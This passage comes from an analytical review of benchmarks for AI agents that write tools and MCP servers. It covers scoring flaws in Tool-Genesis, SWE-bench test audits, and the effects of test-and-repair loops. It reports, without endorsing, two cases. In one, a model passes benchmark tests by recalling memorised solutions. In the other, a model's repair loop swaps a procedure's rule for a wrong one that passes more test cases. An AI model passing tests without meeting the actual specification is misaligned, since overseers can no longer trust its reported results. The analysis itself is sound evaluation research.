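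The results suggest that the researchers calculated something other than the printed formula. When Qwen3-4B wrote its servers in a single pass, none of them started, and its success score was 0.000. Under the printed formula, a generated score of 0 gives 1 minus the reference score, so the average could be zero only if the reference tools were perfect on every task. Every other model would then have scored zero too, but they didn't. Either a separate rule gives zero to servers that don't start, or the printed formula is a mistake. It's hard to tell which without the code, so it's safer to use the success scores to compare models than to read them as percentages of human performance.

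### Whether early scores predict usefulness

If interface match and unit tests predicted task success well, their flaws would matter less. Xia and colleagues test this with a measure they call signal-validation alignment. For each server *i*, let *s* be an early score, such as Schema-F1, and let *r* be its later success on tasks. Then

alignment = Σ *s*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / (Σ *s*ᵢ + number of servers with *s* = 0)

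The alignment of Schema-F1 was 0.19 for servers that Qwen3-235B wrote in a single pass and 0.58 for those it wrote with a test-and-repair loop. The researchers take increases like this as evidence that the early scores become better predictors once an agent can repair its code.

The formula doesn't support that conclusion by itself, because it is an average of task success, weighted by the early score. If every server had a perfect Schema-F1 and a task success of 0.58, alignment would also be 0.58, although Schema-F1 would predict nothing. Alignment rises whenever the tools become more useful in general. A correlation, or a comparison of task success between servers with high and low early scores, would have been a better test.

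### When hidden tests assume unstated details

Tests that depend on unstated names are also a problem for ordinary coding benchmarks, and SWE-bench is the best-documented case. In this 2023 benchmark, a model receives a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and must fix the problem in the code. The benchmark grades the result with hidden tests taken from the change that the project's maintainers accepted. The maintainers wrote those tests to check their own solution, so a test may rely on details missing from the report.

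OpenAI tried to remove such problems in 2024. It had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers for each, and published 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The results of a second review appear in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). This time at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

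- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required particular details of the implementation, so they rejected many correct solutions.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description didn't ask for.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 138 audited problems were not a random sample, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. That percentage represents 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the rest.

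One of the narrow tests concerns pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code. The report was a request for pyreverse to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The maintainers' solution included a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the report doesn't mention. A model that solved the problem with a function called anything else would fail with an import error before the tests checked any of its work.

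An example of a wide test comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The bug report described one missing solution in the function `nthroot_mod`, but the maintainers fixed three separate issues in the same change. Models often fixed the reported issue but failed the tests for the other two.

A model can pass tests like these if it has memorized the original solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't require. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

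The same could happen in Tool-Genesis, because its reference servers are public. A model trained on the Airbnb server might reproduce its names and arguments, and so score well on interface match without being better at inferring an interface from a requirement.

### The cost of stating every detail

SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement in February 2026, adds a list of requirements to each task to tell the model everything the tests assume. The day after OpenAI's recommendation, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks. It found that the lists often went far beyond what the tests needed, including details of the original solution that no test checked.

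Some tests in the audit had the opposite fault and barely checked the requested feature. In one task, users had to be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. Another test required a wrong answer. It passed only if the operator "is not one of" returned false for the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, which does not contain 3.

OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks itself. It reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that agents supervised by researchers found 200 broken tasks and human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

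If the requirements in a tool-creation benchmark gave every name, argument and result field, the tests would be fair, but the agent would have no interface to design. Tool-Genesis has to leave choices open to measure how agents make them, so its scoring has to accept more than one answer.

### Telling an error from an open choice

In OpenAI's second audit, the investigating agents could read the rest of the project, where nearby code or a naming convention often showed what an ambiguous description meant. They treated a task as truly underspecified only when nothing available to the model resolved the ambiguity.

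An agent that writes a server from scratch may have no nearby code, but it can sometimes consult the data source or the protocol's rules. The interface it writes also affects which results are correct. If the requirement doesn't specify a temperature unit but the tool's description specifies Celsius, a result in Fahrenheit is wrong.

Suppose the requirement is "Let an agent get the current weather in any city," and the reference tool takes `location` and returns Fahrenheit. Some differences from the reference are errors and some are not:

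| What the agent's tool does | Error or open choice? |
|---|---|
| Returns yesterday's weather | Error, because the requirement asks for current weather |
| Takes `city` in place of `location` | Open choice |
| Returns Celsius and labels it | Open choice |
| Promises Celsius but returns Fahrenheit | Error, because it contradicts its own interface |
| Rejects city names with accents | Error, because the requirement covers any city |
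| Returns an empty result for a misspelled city | Open choice, but a poor one |

The last row is the hardest to score. The requirement doesn't say what should happen, so a test that requires a particular error message would be unfair. But an empty result can mislead a caller, as in the lodging search. A benchmark could have one score for correctness and another for whether the output could mislead a caller.

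For choices the requirements leave open, an adapter could translate each test into the agent's interface, for example by renaming `location` to `city` and converting the result to Fahrenheit before comparing it. But someone has to write an adapter for every generated server, and an adapter that supplies missing fields or corrects bad values could hide real bugs.

This distinction affects how to interpret a result in *Beyond Task Completion*. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 work through sequences of tasks in three different ways, writing tools as it went. They then tested each of the 222 tools on hidden inputs for the capability its task required, such as decoding an unfamiliar binary format, and 215 (96.8%) got every answer wrong.

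Kaliyev and Maryanskyy conclude that the agents wrote tools that fit the example they were given and failed on anything else. This is plausible, especially for unfamiliar formats. As evidence that the tests were fair, they report that hand-written reference tools passed all of them, and that one agent-written tool, a record validator, passed every hidden test for its capability in all three repetitions.

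But the reference tools show only that someone who knows the expected inputs and outputs can pass. The paper doesn't establish that the agents had the same information. In a separate experiment with a Sonnet model, one of the tools that got every answer wrong was `hmac_sha256`, which computes a standard cryptographic code using Python's built-in libraries. That would be hard to get wrong on every input, so the tests may have expected different arguments or a different encoding of the result.

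Another possibility is that the tests covered more than the tool was meant to do. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy tested each tool against the whole capability that its task needed, and `hmac_sha256` looks like a helper for a larger job. A correct helper would fail tests written for the complete job. Helpers may have been common among the 222 tools. One of the three methods produced 119 tools in three repetitions of sessions that covered 16 capabilities, while one tool per capability in each repetition would have made 48.

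The 96.8% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of tools that were entirely wrong. Finding the actual share would require reading the failed outputs and separating wrong values from results in an unexpected form and from helpers that were run against the wrong tests.

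## One-shot creation compared with test-and-repair loops

In one-shot creation, the model writes the interface and the code in a single pass without running them. If it imports a library under the wrong name, the server won't start, and the model has no chance to detect the error.

In a test-and-repair loop, the agent runs its draft, reads the result and rewrites the code. Most loops follow roughly this outline:

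```
draft = write(requirement)
repeat up to N times:
    result = run(draft, trial_input)
    if looks_right(result):
        return draft
    cause = diagnose(draft, result)
    draft = rewrite(draft, cause)
return draft
```

The agent needs a trial input to test the tool, and more rounds of repair won't reveal a fault that this input doesn't trigger. It also needs some way to tell whether a result looks right. A crash is obvious, but an incorrect price in the expected format isn't, unless the agent already knows the price. If the agent uses all its rounds, this version of the loop returns a draft that the agent has never run.

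Loops also differ in how much feedback the agent gets. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) describes a benchmark for embedded software, the programs that run inside devices, with four levels:

| Level | What the agent sees |
|---|---|
| Blind one-shot | Nothing. It submits once, without the means to check its work |
| Self-check | The results of its own builds, runs and tests |
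| Pass or fail | Also whether each submission passed the hidden tests |
| Full feedback | Also the details of what failed in the hidden tests |

An agent that starts from a plain-language requirement usually has no access to hidden tests, so self-check is the realistic level of feedback for most tool creation. Tool-Genesis and ToolMaker both use it. Many studies of code repair use full feedback instead, and their gains are probably larger than an agent writing tools could expect.

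### Tool-Genesis with and without the loop

Xia and colleagues tested 14 models on both one-shot creation and a test-and-repair loop. In the loop, a model could take up to ten steps. At each step it reasoned about what to do, took an action such as running its server in a sandbox, and read the result. A model needed some steps to run its code, so it could rewrite the code fewer than ten times. The models never saw the unit tests.

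These are the scores for seven of the models, published in March 2026. Each cell gives the one-shot score, then the loop score.

| Model | Launch | Schema-F1 | Hard unit tests | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.759 → 0.941 | 0.688 → 0.867 | 0.161 → 0.246 | 0.372 → 0.604 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.738 → 0.756 | 0.675 → 0.691 | 0.129 → 0.145 | 0.330 → 0.433 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.140 → 0.977 | 0.116 → 0.912 | 0.037 → 0.255 | 0.103 → 0.581 |
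| Kimi K2 | 0.372 → 0.976 | 0.342 → 0.898 | 0.087 → 0.235 | 0.215 → 0.585 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.012 → 0.964 | 0.012 → 0.821 | 0.000 → 0.180 | 0.012 → 0.472 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.333 → 0.971 | 0.320 → 0.722 | 0.108 → 0.212 | 0.287 → 0.472 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.012 → 0.694 | 0.011 → 0.646 | 0.001 → 0.121 | 0.012 → 0.332 |

All 14 models improved on all four measures. Even with the loop, though, no model scored above 0.26 on the hard unit tests.

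The launch scores changed most. Gemini 3 Flash went from about 12 working servers out of 86 to about 84, and Claude Haiku 3.5 went from one to about 83. A server can fail to start for reasons that have little to do with its purpose. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) lists several, such as a required value missing from the launch configuration or a required file missing from the package. A server can also start but be unusable because it prints log messages into the same stream as its protocol messages.

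A jump as large as Haiku's suggests that the model made the same small mistake in almost every server, perhaps by calling the MCP library in a way that no longer works. That is a guess, because Xia and colleagues don't report the error messages.

### How much of the gain comes from launching

Dividing Schema-F1 by the launch score gave a rough average for the servers that started, assuming that servers that don't start get zero. The same calculation works for the other measures under the same assumption.

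| Model | Schema-F1 ÷ launch | Hard unit tests ÷ launch | Task success ÷ launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.91 → 0.92 | 0.21 → 0.26 | 0.49 → 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.17 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.83 → 0.93 | 0.26 → 0.26 | 0.74 → 0.59 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.58 → 0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.96 → 0.74 | 0.32 → 0.22 | 0.86 → 0.49 |

More of GPT-5.1's servers started in the loop, so the benchmark could score more of them. This, rather than better interface design, probably explains why its Schema-F1 rose from 0.688 to 0.867, because its interface score per launched server only rose from 0.91 to 0.92. This explanation is inferred from averages, since there are no published scores for individual servers.

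One weakness of this inference is that the servers that start on the first try may be the simplest ones, with few tools and obvious arguments. If Gemini's 12 one-shot successes were easy cases, its average would be a poor guide to the other 74. The loop adds harder servers to the average, which would lower it even if the loop improved every server.

That could explain why Qwen3-235B's interface score per launched server fell from 0.96 to 0.74. Its format compliance also fell in the loop, from 0.884 to 0.686, as did that of five other models. These models may also have damaged the interface during repair by sometimes dropping a tool or changing the tool list to get a server running.

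GPT-4.1's launch score barely changed, so its results show most clearly what the loop does besides helping servers launch. Its task success still rose by 0.10, and the extra launches would account for only about 0.01 of that, so running the code seems to have improved servers that would have started anyway. Its score on the hard unit tests rose by only 0.016, which suggests that the loop improved ordinary use much more than the handling of boundary cases and invalid inputs.

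As with Gemini 3 Flash's hard score, some figures in Xia and colleagues' text conflict with their table. They report that the loop raised Qwen3-235B's task success from 0.193 to 0.622, but the table gives 0.287 and 0.472. They report a one-shot launch score of 0.938 for Qwen3-32B, but the table gives 0.282. The table has the latest figures, according to its caption, so those in the text probably come from an earlier run.

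The mismatch affects one of the researchers' conclusions. According to the text, Qwen3-32B beats the larger Qwen3-235B in a single pass but loses to it with the loop, and the researchers infer that using feedback is a separate ability that grows with scale. In the table, however, the larger model wins in a single pass (0.287 to 0.178) and narrowly loses with the loop (0.472 to 0.495).

### Losses from stage to stage

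Xia and colleagues also report what percentage of the work remains after each level of scoring, for four sizes of Qwen3. The first level covers format and launch, and the last covers task success.

| Model | One-shot, first level | One-shot, last level | Loop, first level | Loop, last level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.11% | about 0.12% | 65.34% | 8.85% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.52% | 3.99% | 84.06% | 7.97% |
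| Qwen3-32B | 24.84% | 5.44% | 83.02% | 15.69% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.60% | 9.47% | 91.36% | 30.01% |

They don't define what the percentages count. It can't be whole servers, because 0.12% of 86 is about a tenth of one.

Far more work passed the first level with the loop, but the work that passed was not much more likely to reach the last level. For Qwen3-235B, the share that did was 30% in one pass and 33% with the loop. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 23% to 9%. Xia and colleagues conclude that repair mainly removes early structural failures and leaves the later checks as the bottleneck, and these figures support that. An agent that runs its own server can tell immediately if it didn't start, but may never notice that a price filter ignores fees.

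### ToolMaker's loop

ToolMaker, which starts with the arguments and one example call, follows a procedure that Wölflein and colleagues published in 2025:

1. An agent installs the scientific repository in a container, which is an isolated software environment, and ToolMaker saves a snapshot of it.
2. An agent explores the repository. The model then writes a plan and a first draft of the function.
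3. ToolMaker restores the snapshot and runs the draft on the example call.
4. The model judges whether the output is plausible for the task and whether the logs contain errors. If it finds no problem, ToolMaker returns the tool.
5. If it does find one, an agent inspects the files that the run left behind and works out the cause. The model rewrites the function and adds a short summary of the attempt to its notes, and the process goes back to step 3.

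Restoring the snapshot prevents a draft from succeeding only because an earlier draft left a useful file behind. The summaries record what the model has tried, so it doesn't have to reread every log. The published algorithm has no fixed limit on the number of rounds.

TM-Bench, the benchmark that came with ToolMaker, tests each tool on two or three new calls and counts it as correct only if it passes every unit test. Using GPT-4o, ToolMaker got 12 of 15 tools right at an average cost of $0.94 per tool. OpenHands, a general software-engineering agent, got 3 of 15 right with the same model, at an average of $0.15 per tool.

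Like ToolMaker, OpenHands can run code, and its prompt encouraged it to test its work, so these results don't compare a loop with one-shot creation. Much of the gap came from installation. OpenHands had to write an installation script, which crashed in seven of the 15 tasks. ToolMaker builds its script by recording the commands its agent used to install the software. On the eight tasks where OpenHands's script worked, ToolMaker got six tools right and OpenHands got three.

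The test-and-repair loop mattered in some tasks. One tool had to train a classifier on microscope slides, which first required extracting numerical features from the images. ToolMaker identified this missing step from failed runs and produced a correct tool after nine rounds.

The number of rounds also suggests that the loop's main danger was stopping too early on a draft that only looked right, though with so few tools this could be chance. Four tools have a count of one, the lowest in the results, which probably means that the model accepted the first draft. Two of those four were wrong. Of the 11 tools that took more rounds, only one was wrong, and ToolMaker had spent nine rounds on it.

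One of the two wrong first drafts was a tool that predicts which parts of a protein touch each other. It passed two of its three test calls. The protein sequence in the third call contained a mask token, a symbol for a hidden part of the sequence, but the example call had none. When Wölflein and colleagues added a mask token to the example and reran ToolMaker, the new tool passed all three. The model could already handle the symbol, but the original task gave no indication that it might appear.

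None of the model changes tested improved the results. With OpenAI's o3-mini, ToolMaker got nine tools right and OpenHands got one. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenHands got two right.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy tried a loop modelled on ToolMaker's in April 2026, with Claude Haiku 4.5, and found no benefit. Agents that wrote tools in one pass completed 35.8% of the checked tasks, compared with 29.2% for those that used the loop and 33.7% for those that made no tools. The loop produced only 18 tools, while one pass produced 114. The difference in completion rates between one pass and the loop was not statistically significant, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 13 points. The experiment also lacked the repository and example inputs that ToolMaker relies on, so the loop had much less to test against.

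### Feedback or extra attempts

A test-and-repair loop gives a model more attempts as well as more information. Even without using any error messages, a model would succeed more often with ten attempts than with one, so a fair test compares repair with an equal number of fresh attempts.

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repairing failed programs with generating new ones, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama on programming puzzles. The gains from repair were often small and sometimes absent. GPT-4 did best when it started from a varied set of drafts. Ten drafts with one repair each gave a pass rate about 5% higher, in relative terms, than 20 fresh attempts. Two drafts with ten repairs each gave a rate about 3% lower than 22 fresh attempts.

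Diagnosis was the weak step in repair. When human programmers, rather than GPT-4, explained the bugs, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. Explanations from a stronger model also helped the weaker models.

Newer models repair their code more reliably. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models up to five attempts at short Python problems and showed them the error message after each failure. Every model improved. On one set of problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate rose from 63.8% to 86.8% after one repair and 93.8% after four. The first two repairs produced 76% to 95% of the total gain.

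Models fixed about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, but only about 45% of errors where the program ran but gave a wrong answer. Tool-Genesis similarly reports large gains in launching but small gains on the hard unit tests.

But Arimbur's main results compare repair with a single attempt. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) used a stricter control with three small models. After a failure, a model either started over from the original problem or was given its failed program and the test results, with up to eight retries.

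| Model size | Fresh attempts | Failed program and test results | Failed program and a notice that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 73.5% | 70.9% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 81.0% | 80.2% |

The two smaller models did better when they started afresh than when they saw their failed programs. Comparing feedback only with a single attempt would have suggested that it helped the smallest model by 12.2 points. Giving models the test results was not measurably better than telling them only that the program had failed. Verma attributes these results to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program returned a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for models that started afresh.

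The loop's disadvantage shrank as the first attempts got better, and the two methods tied at 7 billion parameters. An agent that writes MCP servers would normally run on a much larger model, so Verma's result is only weak evidence that a loop would do harm there. The result is still a good reason to compare loops with fresh attempts, a control that Tool-Genesis doesn't have.

Its launch scores do allow a rough check. If *p* is the chance that a server starts on one attempt, then the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts starts is

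1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

For Claude Haiku 3.5, *p* is 0.012, so the formula gives 0.11 for ten fresh attempts, while the model reached 0.964 with the loop. For Gemini 3 Flash, the formula gives 0.78, and the loop score was 0.977. The formula overestimates the success of fresh attempts because ten tries help less when a few servers are easy and the rest are nearly impossible.

So fresh attempts alone probably can't explain Haiku's improvement. They could explain GPT-5.1's, since its chance of success was already 0.759 on the first try. The check assumes that new attempts would succeed about as often as the one Xia and colleagues recorded. They used the setting that makes a model's output most predictable, and more varied attempts might do better or worse.

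The Tool-Genesis loop adds both running the code and the chance to reread and revise it, and either could help. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in a study of bug fixing. The agents could always read files and revise their work over many turns, but in one condition the researchers told them not to run the project's code and left its dependencies uninstalled.

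Lin and colleagues found that running code made almost no difference to how many problems coding agents solved. On 200 problems from SWE-bench, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 64% when it ran code and 63% when it didn't. Across Claude Code and Codex, which used GPT-5.2, the average gap was 1.25 percentage points and not statistically significant. Claude Code used less than half as many tokens when it didn't run code. These models may have seen some of the original fixes in training, so the researchers repeated the test with an older open model, which solved 10% with or without running code.

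This result probably doesn't carry over to writing a new server. A SWE-bench project already runs. The agents found the right file more than 95% of the time and often needed only one edit. An agent writing a server from scratch can get the library, the launch command and every tool wrong, and the first run exposes many of those mistakes.

The study helps explain why the later Tool-Genesis scores stay low. In 81% to 100% of the commercial agents' failures, the code had passed the agents' own checks. More rounds wouldn't have helped, because the agents found nothing to repair.

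### Results on MCP servers with newer models

The newest models tested in Tool-Genesis date from late 2025, and the newest in TM-Bench are older. Neither benchmark seems to have any published scores for models released in 2026, so their figures probably understate what current models can do.

The closest evidence on a 2026 model comes from Taraghi and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.4 mini in November on 60 real bugs from 25 repositories of MCP servers. The agent received a bug report and the faulty code, and could submit a candidate fix to an evaluator that reported what was still wrong. It fixed 34 bugs in its first run and 41 within three separate runs. A simpler agent with the same model and the same per-run limits fixed 18 and 26, respectively.

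Half of the 34 first-run fixes passed the evaluator's check on the first try. The other 17 needed feedback on at least one failed candidate. Without that feedback, the agent would presumably have fixed about 17 bugs, close to the simpler agent's 18. This suggests that most of the difference between the two agents comes from the feedback, and little from the special tools for inspecting MCP projects. The agent hardly used the most specialized of those tools.

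The model mattered about as much as the agent. GPT-4.1 mini, which is also in Tool-Genesis, fixed 15 bugs in its first run with the better agent, less than half of GPT-5.4 mini's total.

The agent fixed all six bugs in tool schemas and tool listings. In the first run, it fixed only 2 of 12 bugs when the evaluator checked configuration or packaging, compared with 32 of 48 when the evaluator checked how the server behaved. Some failed repairs fixed only part of the problem. After one of them, a failed request returned the correct error code but not the required message.

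These results come from an easier setting than tool creation. A human had already designed each server, and the evaluator that gave the agent feedback also scored it. An agent that starts with only a requirement gets no feedback from such an evaluator.

*Code2MCP* (2025) presents a system that converts code repositories into MCP servers and lists the outcome for each repository. Of the first 15 listed repositories, seven ran successfully on the first try. Three of the other eight eventually became working servers, one of them with no recorded repair. The remaining five still failed after one to three rounds of repair.

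### Training a model to write tools

A loop uses time and tokens for every new tool. Xia and colleagues tried to reduce both by training Qwen3-8B on records of successful loops. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 create tools for a separate pool of servers, which produced about 1,000 records. They kept the 500 whose final servers followed the standard, ran, and passed the automatic checks.

Each record supplied two kinds of training example. One paired the requirement with a finished schema and server, to teach one-shot creation. The other paired a faulty draft and its error output with a corrected version, to teach repair. The model went through the data three times.

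| Qwen3-8B | One-shot, before → after training | Loop, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Format compliance | 0.686 → 0.826 | 0.718 → 0.906 |
| Launch | 0.012 → 0.047 | 0.694 → 0.777 |
| Schema-F1 | 0.011 → 0.046 | 0.653 → 0.736 |
| Task success | 0.012 → 0.026 | 0.336 → 0.399 |

Training on 500 examples helped in both settings, but the trained model still launched only about four of 86 servers in one pass, while the untrained model launched about 60 with a test-and-repair loop. Small changes may partly reflect variation between runs, since these results don't match the main results.

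With the test-and-repair loop, launch success and Schema-F1 both rose by 0.083, so most of the apparent improvement in the interfaces may come from more servers starting.

The SMITH system in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (August 2026) moves the testing into training. A small model, Qwen3-4B, reads four solved problems of one kind and writes a function with a schema. A recent copy of the model then attempts 16 harder problems by calling the function, and the reward for the tool increases with the number of correct answers. In the other half of training, the model answers questions with tools from a shared pool and sees only their schemas, so an unclear schema leads to wrong answers and a lower reward.

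One further reward depends on whether the schema and code agree, and another on how a language model rates the tool's quality. The harder test problems matter because a function that merely fits the four easy examples will fail many of the harder ones.

On ten kinds of problem that were absent from training, the trained model averaged about 80%. These were the main alternatives:

| Method | Average on unseen kinds of problem |
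|---|---|
| SMITH, 4 billion parameters | about 80% |
| CRAFT's method, same model without training | 76.5% |
| Cai and colleagues' method, untrained model with 30 billion parameters | 74.1% |
| Cai and colleagues' method, same small model trained to imitate GPT-4.1 | 65.8% |
| Cai and colleagues' method, same small model without training | 58.3% |

Rewarding tools that worked was more effective than copying a stronger model's tools. SMITH's lead over CRAFT's method, which needs no training, is only about three points. SMITH also had solved examples to learn from and puzzles with exact answers to test against. A requirement such as "let an agent compare places to stay" comes with neither, so using this reward to train a model to fill the gaps in such a request would require another source of correct results.

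## Filling gaps from live systems and from the requirement's author

An agent can settle what a requirement leaves open by guessing from convention, by investigating the system that the tool will use, or by asking the person who wrote the requirement. In the lodging example, different gaps call for different methods:

| Open choice | Best way to settle it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to call an argument `location` or `city` | Guess | Either name works if the schema and the code agree |
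| Which field of a listing holds the total price | Look at a real listing | The answer is in the data, and the user is unlikely to know it |
| What the site returns for a place with no reviews | Look at many listings | The first few may all have reviews |
| Whether "under 900" means pounds or dollars | Ask | Only the user knows |

Investigation can have side effects. A search changes nothing, but an agent that tries out a booking service to learn how it works may book a room.

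### How Amazon's pipeline writes a tool

The best evidence on investigation comes from Amazon's alarm system, because Kujanpää and colleagues measured what live data added to a written procedure. The procedure is a decision tree with 44 checks and 19 actions. Some checks test whether a metric has crossed an alert threshold, some look for a cause, and others must pass before the agent takes an expensive action. For example, before shutting down a robot with a faulty suction cup, the agent must check that the other robots can handle the flow of packages, or that keeping the faulty one running would be worse.

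The procedure leaves out field names, data types, how to treat missing values and what to do when a value exactly equals a threshold, because it was written for people, who can use their knowledge of the warehouse or look at the data.

The pipeline writes one tool for each of the 44 checks. Every tool has the same signature. It takes a warehouse, a time and a "context", which holds the site's settings and the verdicts of earlier steps, and it returns a verdict with supporting details. The pipeline works like this:

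1. A data-collecting agent works through three sample cases against the live data. It writes queries, reads the results and reaches a verdict, which the pipeline marks right or wrong. The record of this work is a trace. It contains the query code, the data that came back and the marks.
2. A second model, the tool-maker, reads the text of the step, its place in the decision tree and the traces. It then writes the tool.
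3. The pipeline runs the tool on all the labelled training cases for that step.
4. If any verdicts are wrong, a model writes a short diagnosis and the tool-maker rewrites the code. This can happen up to three times, and the pipeline keeps the version that passes the most training cases.

Kujanpää and colleagues scored the tools on 8,022 held-out cases, or about 182 per tool. A tool failed if it gave even one wrong verdict. They repeated most configurations 30 times and averaged the pass rates of the 44 tools.

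To produce the labels, subject-matter experts explained the logic of each step, and the researchers turned those explanations into a program and ran it on historical data. In effect, the labels are the experts' answers to thousands of small questions about what the procedure means, so the pipeline combines investigation with a form of asking. An agent with only a requirement and a live system could collect the data in the traces, but it would have no labels for scoring its tools or guiding repairs. The researchers also built a variant that works without labels. With only five labelled cases per step, Claude Opus 4.6 still reached a pass@1 of 91.8%.

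### What traces and repair each added

These are the pass@1 results for four tool-making models:

| What the tool-maker had | GLM-4.7 | GLM-5 | Qwen3 235B | GLM-4.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure only | 75.7% | 76.8% | 74.2% | 56.4% |
| Procedure and traces | 84.9% | 83.4% | 71.6% | 60.4% |
| Procedure and repair | 89.3% | 88.0% | 79.9% | 58.7% |
| Procedure, traces and repair | 94.5% | 93.6% | 81.1% | 65.8% |

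For GLM-4.7, traces alone added 9.2 points, repair alone added 13.6 and the two together added 18.8. So they fixed some of the same errors, but each also fixed errors that the other didn't.

Spending more on repair did not make up for missing traces:

| GLM-4.7 configuration | Tokens for all 44 tools | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repair only, four rounds | 635,000 | 89.3% |
| Repair only, three rounds, three diagnoses tried in each | 982,000 | 87.0% |
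| Trace of one case, three rounds of repair | 596,000 | 91.2% |
| Traces of three cases, three rounds of repair | 799,000 | 94.5% |

The likely reason is that a failed case contains little information. It gives the model only the inputs, the expected verdict and the tool's verdict. If the tool returned false instead of true, it may have read the wrong field, compared text with a number, or mishandled a boundary value, and the failed case doesn't show which. A trace shows the actual data and a query that ran on it, which rules out many wrong diagnoses.

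Results with Opus 4.6 support this explanation. After three rounds of repair without traces, Opus did slightly worse when it wrote a diagnosis before each rewrite (90.5%) than when it only rewrote the code (91.6%). With traces, it did better with a diagnosis (94.5%) than without one (92.8%).

But Opus scored nearly as high by repair alone. It reached 94.3% after ten rounds, using 556,000 tokens, compared with 94.5% and 395,000 tokens when it had traces, so traces reduced its token use by 29%. Perhaps a stronger model can work out more about the data from failed verdicts. The comparison between the models isn't quite even, because Kujanpää and colleagues report no ten-round run for GLM-4.7.

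Traces can also mislead a weaker model. Qwen3 235B scored 2.6 points lower with traces than with the procedure alone, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The researchers read its failed tools and found that it had drawn wrong conclusions about the data, such as which source to query and what type of value a column held. Some of these tools crashed, or returned "no data" on cases the model had handled correctly without traces.

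### Errors that data fixed and errors that it didn't

One of Amazon's tools should return true when there are no violations. Models kept adding a condition that the count must be above zero, which is sensible in many programs but wrong here. The data-collecting agent sometimes made the same mistake. When it did, its verdict was marked incorrect in the trace, based on the experts' labels, so the tool-maker left the condition out. The live data alone would not have corrected this error.

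Another common mistake was rounding a number before comparing it with a threshold. For example, if an alarm requires an error rate of at least 5%, a rate of 4.96% should not trigger it, but it will if the code first rounds to one decimal place. The data-collecting agent didn't round, and showing its code to the tool-maker helped prevent the error.

The errors that remained after both traces and repair were concentrated in a few steps. GLM-4.7 produced a passing tool in all 30 runs for 38 of the 44 steps. For the three hardest steps, it succeeded in 19, 3 and 0 of the 30 runs. Even the failed tools for those steps missed only one to three of roughly 200 cases, so Amazon could still use them. In the deployed library, 42 of the 44 tools passed every held-out case.

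Four tools accounted for almost all the remaining errors. Three failed on unusual inputs, such as null values and negative denominators. Neither the procedure nor the training cases covered these inputs, so the repair loop had no such failures to fix.

The fourth tool, which checks that a conveyor belt is empty enough before the agent recommends reducing staff, got worse during repair. For each quarter of the belt, the procedure requires the average over the five minutes up to the latest reading, and excludes readings more than ten minutes old. The first draft did almost that, but it left out readings exactly five minutes old, and six training cases failed. By the second round of repair, the model had replaced the five-minute average with a ten-minute average. Fewer cases failed, but the code no longer followed the procedure.

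A wrong rule can pass more tests than a nearly correct one because the tests check only the verdict. The data appear to come in five-minute intervals. Suppose that one part of the belt was 20% full at 12:00, 40% full at 12:05 and 10% full at 12:10, and that the limit is 20%:

| Version | Readings used | Average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The procedure | 12:05 and 12:10 | 25% | Too full |
| First draft | 12:10 | 10% | Empty enough, which is wrong |
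| After repair | All three | 23% | Too full, which is right by luck |

The correct repair was to change one "greater than" sign to "greater than or equal to". An agent that saw only the verdicts had no reason to prefer that change to the ten-minute average. It could have looked for a reason in the procedure, but the wording there was ambiguous.

Kujanpää and colleagues then tried to remove the causes, using Opus. Adding labelled cases for the unusual inputs raised pass@1 from 94.5% to 96.6%, and clarifying the procedure as well raised it to 99.9%. One tool in 44 accounts for only 2.3 points, so the 3.3-point gain from clarification probably came from fixing some of the unusual inputs as well as the averaging window. By this stage, better wording helped more than a better model, since GLM-4.7 and Opus had both stopped at 94.5% with the original wording.

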